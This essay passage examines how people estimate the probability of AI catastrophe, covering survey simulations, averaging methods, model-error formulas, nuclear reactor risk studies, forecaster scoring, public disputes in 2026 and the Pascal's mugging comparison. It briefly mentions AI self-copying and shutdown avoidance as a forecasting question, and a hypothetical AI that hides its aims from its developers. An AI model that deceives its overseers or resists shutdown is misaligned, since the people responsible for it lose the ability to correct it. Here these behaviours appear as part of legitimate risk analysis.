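*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry by the health economist Bates, applied a simulation of this kind to AI. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss existential risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but he assumed that someone builds AGI, set no deadline for the catastrophe, and separated out cases where people deliberately give the system a catastrophic task.

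Respondents' direct estimates of the chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe averaged 23.2%, while multiplying their average answers for the six stages gave 18.7%. For self-described experts, the same two figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question into stages therefore lowered the estimate by about a fifth overall and about a quarter among the experts. This gives some support to the complaint that stages make a risk look smaller, but the effect was modest, and the survey can't show which estimate was closer to the truth.

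Bates thought that multiplying averages hid how uncertain the answers were, so he had a computer pick one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. A single low answer makes the whole product small, because the other answers can't exceed 100% and so can't raise it. His headline figure was 1.6%. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while around 5% of them were 50% or higher.

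### Which average the 1.6% is

The figure is the geometric mean of the odds, not the ordinary mean or the median. Calculating it exactly would involve converting all 5,000 simulated probabilities into odds, multiplying them together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back into a probability. Bates used a close approximation. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was 9.65%, six times as high.

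For someone who takes the simulated risks as real possibilities, 1.6% can't be the right credence, because the 5% of cases with a risk of at least 50% alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean risk.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of landing heads, and a bet on it pays $80 for heads and loses $20 for tails. The mean chance of heads is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, so anyone who relied on it would expect to lose about $11 and would turn the bet down.

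There are good reasons to use the geometric mean to combine forecasts from different people. If three forecasters give odds of 1:10, 1:100 and 1:1,000, the geometric mean is 1:100, whereas the ordinary mean depends almost entirely on the first forecast. The geometric mean also correctly treats 99.99% as much more confident than 99%. Bates said he had only a weak preference for it, and that the whole spread of results mattered more than any average. One of his critics accepted it for pooling experts' opinions about a stage, but argued that a person who has already settled on a range of possibilities should bet according to the ordinary mean. That seems right, and it applies to a funder deciding how much to spend on AI safety, because that decision is a bet.

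The geometric mean is also very sensitive to a few extremely low answers. Bates had to change answers of 0% to 1% before he could use it, because odds of zero would have made the average zero. When he removed the most extreme answers in response to a reader's question, the headline figure rose to about 7%.

### The independence assumption

The simulation can combine one person's answer about alignment with another's about disempowerment. This discards any tendency for the same people to be worried or relaxed about several stages at once. Bates acknowledged that the method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", though he thought the correlations in his survey were too weak to overturn his conclusion.

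In a later exchange, he multiplied each respondent's own six answers and averaged the products. The results, with those of the simulation, were:

| | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed at random | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Bates looked mainly at the first column, where keeping each person's answers together makes little difference. In the second column, the one that matters for a bet, keeping them together nearly doubles the result. The survey's 17.3% is almost the same as the 18.7% that the simulation was supposed to correct. Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

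Random mixing could hardly have changed the ordinary mean of the stages. Multiplying the ordinary mean answer to each question gives 9.74%, almost the same as the 9.65% from the 5,000 simulations, as the shortcut for independent stages implies. Most of the fall to 1.6% came from the choice of average.

It is less clear whether to keep the links between one person's answers. They might reflect real connections, since a world where AI is hard to align may also be one where it is hard to stop. But a gloomy temperament could produce the same pattern, and in that case mixing the answers removes an error. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. Both 9.65% and 17.3% are therefore defensible summaries of what these 42 people thought, though 1.6% is not, at least as a figure to bet on.

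### Why the method worked for aliens

Bates took his method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, in which Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) asked why people see no sign of aliens in a galaxy with so many stars. Their toy example multiplies nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. Setting every factor to the midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of it having none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues let the factors vary between 0 and 0.2, 21.45% of their simulated galaxies were empty.

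The average number of civilizations is still 100 in both versions, but the chance of having none changes, because a few low factors would make life rare at every star at once. Their question was about that chance, so the average was a poor guide. The question about AI concerns one future rather than 100 billion stars, so the mean of the product is already the probability of catastrophe.

Bates explains the method with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails, the average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. A reader of Bates's essay gave a parallel example for AI. If God flips a coin to choose between a 3% risk and a 33% risk, the risk is 18%, and there is no paradox for the spread between the two values to resolve.

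Bates also drew a stronger conclusion, that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. This treats the spread of opinions as a spread of possible worlds. One respondent might answer 50% because they think the outcome depends on something like a coin flip, and another because they can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 99%. The survey records the same number for both, although only the second thinks there is an underlying fact to discover.

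Where there is such a fact, the spread is useful. Bates compares the problem to buying a house that appears to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The buyer then learns that houses wired by one local electrician have a 50% chance and all the others have 1%. Insurance priced for a 10% risk is wrong for both kinds of house, and the buyer's best move is to find out who did the wiring. Until then, the buyer should still put the chance of a fire this year at 10%.

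### When the argument itself is wrong

Besides misjudging the probabilities, forecasters may choose the stages badly or base them on a false theory. Such model errors matter most when the final probability is very small.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, the report gives that chance on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

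P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is another weighted average of two cases, one where the argument works and one where it doesn't. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also one in 1,000. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

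A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would have to be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Serious errors also occur in the hard sciences, even when lives depend on the answer. In 1954, American physicists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

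Their main example is the safety of particle colliders, which some people feared could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk from one collider below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in each would mean a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, far more than the risk it was estimating. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people would observe a surviving Earth even if its survival had been very unlikely.

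When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, their new limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so the second half of the formula need not be large. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. But no calculation within physics justifies a figure that low, because the chance of an error somewhere in the physics is much larger.

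### Applying the formula to a tiny AI estimate

Thorstad's 0.00002% for Carlsmith's argument is small enough for model error to matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong, and that the risk in that case is 2%:

0.00002% × 0.95 + 2% × 0.05 ≈ 0.1%

The result is about 5,000 times Thorstad's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so it depends on the 5% and the 2%, which are only illustrative. If the risk when the reasoning is wrong were 0.001% instead of 2%, the total would be about 0.00007%. Ord and colleagues admit that this risk is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Thorstad could also reply that he had allowed for his own mistakes when he chose his figures.

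Most of the gap between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's comes from two stages, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Suppose Thorstad's other figures are right, but for each of these two stages there is a 5% chance that Carlsmith's 40% is the better figure. If the two possible errors are independent, the mean total is about 0.002%. If Thorstad is either right about both or wrong about both, it is about 0.035%. Both means are far above Thorstad's own total, and the second is about 15 times the first because the product is large only when both stages have high probabilities.

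Anyone who uses this argument against Thorstad should also accept it against very high estimates. A person who is 99% sure of catastrophe, and makes the same allowance for error, should lower their estimate to about 94%. Carlsmith's 5% falls only to about 4.9%. Uncertainty about an argument pulls an estimate towards what the person would believe without that argument, so it raises tiny estimates and lowers near-certain ones.

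The formula shows how much confidence a tiny estimate requires, though it doesn't supply evidence about AI. If Thorstad allows a 5% chance that his reasoning is wrong, he can keep the total below one in a million only by thinking the risk would be under about 0.0016% even if that reasoning failed. He would need a separate argument for that. Two independent arguments for safety would help, since the second could still hold if the first failed. Ord and colleagues praise a later analysis of colliders for this reason. It gives one argument that black holes would decay and another that dense stars would not have survived if long-lived black holes were dangerous.

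The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says no analysis can cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, so it relies on safety margins, several layers of protection and monitoring rather than trying to quantify every unknown. AI developers could use the same safeguards without agreeing on the 2% figure.

### Whether unknown errors help the mugger

If the possibility of error can raise an estimate from 0.00002% to 0.1%, it might also raise the probability that the mugger will deliver. Pascal put that probability at 10⁻¹⁶. Suppose he allows a one in a million chance that his whole view of magic is mistaken, and a one in a million chance that the mugger would deliver in that case. The probability rises to about 10⁻¹², and the promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth a million days in expectation instead of 100. Allowing for error has made the offer more attractive, even though the mugger has given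 no new evidence.

Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism for this, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. The expected losses balance, so the person can ignore them.

The cancellation argument works better for the pencil than for the mugger. Nobody has linked the pencil to any disaster, but the mugger has promised a reward for paying, so the possibilities for and against paying him may not cancel exactly.

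Lotteries suggest a further limit on how much an unknown error can raise the probability of any one outcome. Ord and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with the point that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. A ticket buyer may be wrong about how the draw works, but without a reason to think the error favors one ticket, the buyer has to spread that doubt over all of them. Pascal likewise has to divide his doubt among countless incompatible stories about who has magic powers and what they reward. The mugger's share is therefore very small, but the mugger can still name a bigger prize. For anyone who puts no limit on the stakes, the mugger's argument works under the formula, as it already did under the original calculation.

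A stated mechanism changes what the doubt supports, because many different mistakes in Thorstad's reasoning would make the same broad outcome more likely. For example, training might hide bad goals better than he expects, or governments might respond more slowly. A defender can name these mistakes and look for evidence of how common they are, and doesn't need an enormous prize to make a 0.1% chance matter. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the usual reply to the mugging comparison, that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. This reply would work even against someone with Thorstad's credences if they accepted a modest chance of a specific error.

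A defender who appeals to possible errors also has to consider errors that point the other way. Bates gives the example of people who slow AI research out of caution and then face a deadly pandemic without the AI that could have found a cure.

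## How staged estimates have performed, and whether to act on them

Nobody can yet compare a staged estimate of AI catastrophe with the outcome. But engineers have been multiplying probabilities to estimate the risk of rare accidents for more than fifty years, and some of those accidents have since happened. The best-documented case is a study of nuclear power that began before any large American power reactor had melted down.

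### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the chance of a major accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one of the commission's advisers found Rasmussen's plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared to carry it out. The work took three years and cost about $4 million. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the results in the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

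By then, reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a meltdown. That record was too short to show that meltdowns were very rare. If they happened once every 67 reactor-years on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 200 reactor-years.

Rasmussen's team therefore calculated the risk from its parts, using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had data on many of these causes, even for systems that had never failed as a whole.

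Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency cooling then needs one valve and at least one of two pumps. The valve fails 0.75% of the time and each pump 5% of the time, so the chance that cooling fails is

0.0075 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01

and the core melts by this route about once in 100,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team examined thousands of such paths and combined their probabilities. The total was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of 5 in each direction. For the 100 reactors that the team expected by 1980, this meant a chance of 1 in 200 each year. The team put the annual chance of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 or more people at one in a million, the same as for a meteorite.

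### What the reviewers found

After a congressman complained about the study, especially its reassuring summary, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated".

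The reviewers blamed thin data, bad statistics and the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. In the example above, a maintenance crew that left both pumps switched off 1% of the time would double the chance that cooling fails, and multiplying 5% by 5% would miss this. Other errors made the risk look too high. For example, Rasmussen's team gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators had done in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The reviewers saw no way to tell which errors were larger.

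The reviewers still judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. But they cautioned that any such calculation stays open to doubt, because nobody can prove a tree complete. One of the seven reviewers, Frank von Hippel, also doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the meltdown rate was far below the limit set by experience. With 200 reactor-years and no meltdown, that limit was 1 in 67 per reactor-year, and the study's estimate was about 300 times lower.

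In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable, but that it supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the estimates to compare designs or rank accident paths if they took account of the criticisms, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision.

### What happened to the reactors

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the leak cut back the emergency cooling. American reactors had probably run for around 400 reactor-years by then, so the chance of a meltdown that early was about 2% at the study's rate.

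That makes the study look worse than the longer record does. American power reactors have run for well over 4,000 reactor-years without a second core melt. At a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of meltdowns over 4,000 reactor-years is 0.2, and at five times that rate it is 1. A single meltdown in that period favors the higher rate by only about 2 to 1. The comparison is loose, because the accident led to changes in the plants and how people ran them.

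Industry reviewers thought the study had overstated the danger. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, cites a milder industry view that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily by much. So people who disagreed about whether the estimate was too high or too low mostly agreed that it was less certain than it looked.

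Common-cause failure mattered a great deal. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Anyone who treated the meltdowns as independent events, each with a one in 20,000 chance per year, would have put the chance of all three in the same year at one in 8 trillion.

The study did better at identifying which dangers mattered. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human errors contributed heavily to the risk, and both featured in the Three Mile Island accident. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules didn't reflect this finding. An estimate can therefore be useful for deciding which dangers to investigate even when its total is unreliable.

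The reactor engineers had records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for Carlsmith's premises, so we should expect larger errors in his total than in theirs. The same is true of very low estimates, since someone who puts the risk from AI at one in 5 million is extrapolating much further beyond experience than Rasmussen did.

### Missing branches

People who read a fault tree are bad at noticing what it leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in a 2012 collection), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". They asked people to divide 100 imagined cases among the branches.

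Other people saw a tree with three branches missing. The missing causes belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have grown by the total the full-tree group had assigned to the three. When the missing branches were the starting system, ignition and vandalism, the "other" share should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced garage mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

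Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch of a fault tree into two made people think it mattered more, while adding detail had little effect. Later researchers confirmed that people move too little probability to the "other" branch. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations, including that people don't easily think of causes they aren't shown. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject still made the error, but to a lesser degree.

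The same bias would make it hard to allow for the gaps in a list of routes to AI catastrophe, or of ways to survive. Mechanics see plenty of broken cars, which should help them remember the missing causes, but no one has similar experience with AI takeovers.

### When splitting a question helps

Researchers have also tested whether people estimate better when they split a question into parts. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reanalyzed two earlier experiments. Multiplying separate estimates had improved accuracy on nine problems about extreme and uncertain quantities, but not on six that were more ordinary. They then ran their own experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates, and found the same pattern. On the ordinary problems, splitting often made the answers worse.

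Splitting a question probably helps because people have no feel for a very large quantity, such as the number of rolls of film a country uses in a year, but know something about households and cameras. The chance of an AI catastrophe is certainly extreme and uncertain. But most of us know little more about how governments would respond to a trillion dollars of damage from AI than about the chance of catastrophe. These experiments are a reason to try splitting the question, but only weak evidence that multiplying the answers will give an accurate estimate.

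### The argument that nobody can score the forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters of extinction can't earn trust through a good record, as forecasters without data or a tested theory might on other questions. There are no similar events to test them on, nobody will be around to score a correct prediction of extinction, and ordinary scoring methods barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating very small risks.

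They support the last claim with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. The other knows it too but never gives less than 1%. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two predict different events. The second forecaster goes wrong only on the 1% of events whose probability is below the floor, and only slightly. On the logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters for the probability they gave to what happened, the average gap between the two is around

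0.01² = 0.0001

Chance makes individual scores vary by far more than this gap. The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of events, so detecting the gap would take around 100 million forecasts. It would take around a trillion with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

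That goes too far. Nobody has to average over all the forecasts. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a chance of one in a million. About three should happen if the forecasts are right, and almost certainly none will. Since

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

a run of 300 without a single hit would be good evidence of exaggeration. The method fails for AI because there aren't 300 comparable events, so the real obstacle is the lack of a reference class, and the mathematics of scoring adds little to it.

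Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the restriction.

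Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about political legitimacy. They say that a government shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden some people far more than others, and officials should be able to tell those people why. That demand is fair, but reasonable people can also reject the belief that the risk is negligible, and they will bear the consequences if companies act on that belief. Who has to justify a policy is also a separate question from how large the risk is.

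Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think some forecasts are useful to policymakers, such as predictions about what AI will be able to do, or how it will affect jobs, within a few years, because people can score them. In their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself and make society more resilient to many kinds of AI harm, rather than rely on drastic measures against superintelligence.

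### Why declining to estimate doesn't avoid the judgment

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while experts disagree. Letting companies build more powerful systems treats the risk as acceptable, and stopping them treats the benefits as less important, so either choice implies some view of the probability. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that stating the probability makes people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. It adds that stating probabilities works alongside tools such as scenario planning.

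People can sometimes decide whether to support a safety measure without a precise risk estimate. If a measure is worth its cost at any risk of 0.1% or more, someone who thinks the risk is between 0.1% and 20% can support it without choosing a number in that range. The same person can't decide on a measure that is worth its cost only if the risk is above 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, so the practical dispute is mostly about expensive measures that a low estimate wouldn't justify.

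Even the bottom of the range is open to argument. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* rejects the suggestion that superintelligence has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, arguing that it is very unlikely to arrive in any one decade out of all possible decades. That treats the present as a decade picked at random, and the same reasoning would have made airplanes look very unlikely in 1900. But there is no rule for choosing the right reference class, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

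### What the forecasters' record shows so far

Participants in the tournament that began in 2022 and produced the 3% and 0.38% extinction estimates also made forecasts about the near future, including when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on other tests of AI ability, and the superforecasters were further off.

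Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if people were going to trust any of these estimates, they should trust those of the forecasting experts. The results weaken that advice, but they don't show that the AI experts are right about extinction, because in Carlsmith's terms they bear on feasibility and hardly at all on disempowerment.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also had worried and skeptical forecasters look for questions that might settle their dispute. Eleven people from each side spent eight weeks on this in 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median skeptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the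 remaining gap.

One of the best test questions was whether METR or a similar organization would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration like this would raise their estimates. The worried group would be somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one. Otherwise the groups wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about progress in alignment research, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking.

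Even one of the best questions was expected to narrow the gap only slightly, but that expectation depends on how likely the participants thought each answer was. A skeptic at 0.12% who would move to 1% after a positive finding can't consistently give that finding more than a 12% chance, because otherwise their current estimate would have to be higher. A question can therefore look uninformative in advance simply because people expect the answer they already believe, even though they may move a lot if they turn out to be wrong.

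Much of the disagreement is about speed. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the skeptics. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years, not far from the worried group's 40%. The 0.12% alone therefore doesn't show that skeptical forecasters see nothing to worry about.

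One reader of the results reasoned that if an argument can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably too weak to outweigh the fact that long, complicated predictions usually fail. This point deserves some weight, but less now that the mathematics result has shown that a good record in geopolitics doesn't carry over reliably to AI.

### The dispute over 10%

In September 2026 such estimates reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence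 under human control.

The 10% estimate changed as people repeated it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considered current risks low, and presents the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards". A 10% risk without such safeguards is compatible with a 1% risk overall if people are likely to add them. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moves the deadline up by about six years in its headline.

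The other well-known figures also don't all measure the same thing. Axios sets Hubinger's estimate beside Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* also quotes him calling such estimates a wild guess. People inside an AI company may say 10% to express great uncertainty, but most other people hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker say its next plane has a one in ten chance of disaster.

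Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted something like this. They wrote that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example was Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at 15%.

Some critics questioned the motive behind the warnings. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that predictions of doom feed the excitement around AI and help companies raise money, and Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the industry. The suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. It fits Coxon less well, because someone trying to promote an employer would be unlikely to resign. A motive for making a claim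 is a reason to give the claimant's word less weight, but it doesn't affect whether the arguments are sound.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) points out that Scott Alexander's estimate of between one in five and one in three makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison is effective, but the two probabilities are of very different kinds. Traders in election markets lose money when they are wrong, and their forecasts can be checked against many past elections. No such record supports Alexander's figure, or a much lower one.

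The risk estimate doesn't determine the policy either. In *P(doom)*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) shares many of the concerns behind the calls to slow down but doesn't expect extinction. He worries more about what AI will do to people and about a few companies controlling it, and he would rather have powerful models openly available. Someone who put the risk at 10% might consider open models reckless, or might agree with him that concentrated control is part of the danger.

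### Irving's coin flip

In October 2026, Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, called for a pause in AI development. He put the chance that everyone dies at 50%, but did not claim the figure was precise. It reflects several basic debates about AI that remain unresolved, and he doesn't expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course.

Several unresolved debates don't by themselves justify a 50% chance that everyone dies, because the probability depends on whether all of them have to turn out badly or only one. Irving's figure has to come from his judgment about how AI's abilities, its motives and human decisions combine, and other informed people judge these differently.

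Irving's case for acting early depends less on his 50% estimate than on the risk being large enough to matter and there being a good reason to think that waiting won't settle the question in time. The second point has some support, since the skeptics and worried forecasters searched for eight weeks and found no question due by 2030 that they expected to close much of the gap between them. This doesn't show that a pause is the right response. The NRC's rule for its own discredited figure would be sensible here too. Irving's 50% can help people decide which debates to investigate first, but it shouldn't be the main reason for a decision as large as stopping AI development.

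## Whether an action would change the outcome

Someone could accept Irving's 50% and still doubt that anything they did would lower it. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Thornley (2026) uses this doubt to challenge the defenders' usual reply that the danger is too probable for the comparison to Pascal's mugging to hold. He argues that whether a case is a mugging depends on the difference-making probability, the probability that a particular action changes whether the outcome occurs.

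### God's coin

Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time, and everyone knows that heads will send everyone to heaven and tails will send everyone to hell. A stranger claims to be able to make the coin land heads and offers to do it in return for the listener's wallet. The listener thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stranger points out how many people's fates depend on the toss. When the listener calls this a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

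That reply shouldn't persuade anyone. Suppose the listener gives the stranger the same one in 10 quadrillion that Pascal gave the mugger. Paying changes the outcome only if the coin would otherwise have landed tails:

0.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁷

Even if hell were certain, the figure would only double.

Explaining how a disaster would happen doesn't show that a particular action would prevent it. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth. Astronomers could explain exactly how it would kill everyone and show the observations behind the 50%. If a stranger offered to deflect it in exchange for your wallet, the offer would still be a Pascal's mugging, because the astronomers' evidence doesn't show that the stranger could do it. Similarly, instrumental convergence and goal misgeneralization may explain how AI could cause a catastrophe, but neither shows that a particular donation,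 research project or law would prevent one.

The mechanism that makes an AI system dangerous can also make a remedy less likely to work. For example, a system that hides its aims until its developers can no longer correct it is more dangerous than one that doesn't, and it is also harder to catch by testing. Extra work on alignment matters most if the outcome is close, and changes little if the problem turns out to be easy or almost impossible. Someone who puts the risk at 99% because the problem looks hopeless may therefore have less reason to work on it than someone who puts the risk at 30% and thinks the outcome could go either way.

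### A mugger with research papers

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020) is a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue in which the mugger relies on research about existential risk. In a pub, the mugger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The mugger says that the brewery that makes the pub's beer is the only company close to a vaccine, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill, so the future of humanity depends on the descendant buying the mugger a pint.

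Before mentioning the plague, the mugger hands Pascal papers by Bostrom, Ord and the philosopher Nick Beckstead, and Pascal accepts that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future. He gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. Assuming that the plague is real, he gives the story about the pint one in a million. By his own figures, the expected value of buying the pint is

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

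Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early from some other cause. That cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (the dialogue mistakenly gives 200), and he buys the pint.

Unlike Bostrom's mugger, this one describes how the danger would arise and how the payment would prevent it. Pascal correctly makes the second probability in his estimate conditional on the first. But the papers support only the size of the stakes, and nothing supports the plague or the link from the pint to the vaccine. Pascal looks up the papers online to confirm they are genuine, but never checks whether the brewery makes vaccines.

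Suppose that health agencies confirmed the plague and put the chance of extinction at 50%. The value of the pint would rise by a factor of 500 million, to 50 million lives, even though we would have no new reason to think that £2 would help. Someone asking for money can likewise cite good evidence about AI risk without showing that the money would reduce it. Karnofsky addresses this problem by demanding that a charity make a strong case for its own impact.

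In the second half of the dialogue, the mugger points out that every action has some chance of ending humanity. Driving to one shop might mean colliding with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents a story in that shop's favor, in which its calm blue packaging might make a future leader less impulsive. The mugger replies that two such stories are unlikely to balance exactly, so an expected value maximizer has to worry about every trip. The only escape Balfour offers Pascal is to stop maximizing expected value. A less drastic response is to act on a difference between two options only when there is evidence for it, though that also departs from the rule Pascal follows.

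### Small chances that people already act on

Thornley doesn't think AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging. He argues that the outcome is still undecided and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence these leaders through other people.

This makes the chance far larger than the stranger's, but the chance could still fall anywhere in a wide range. If each of four people in a chain has a 10% chance of persuading the next, a message gets through one time in 10,000. At 1% each, it gets through one time in 100 million. The leader's decision then has to prevent a catastrophe. Some people can shorten the chain by meeting with legislators or their staff, who often agree to see members of the public.

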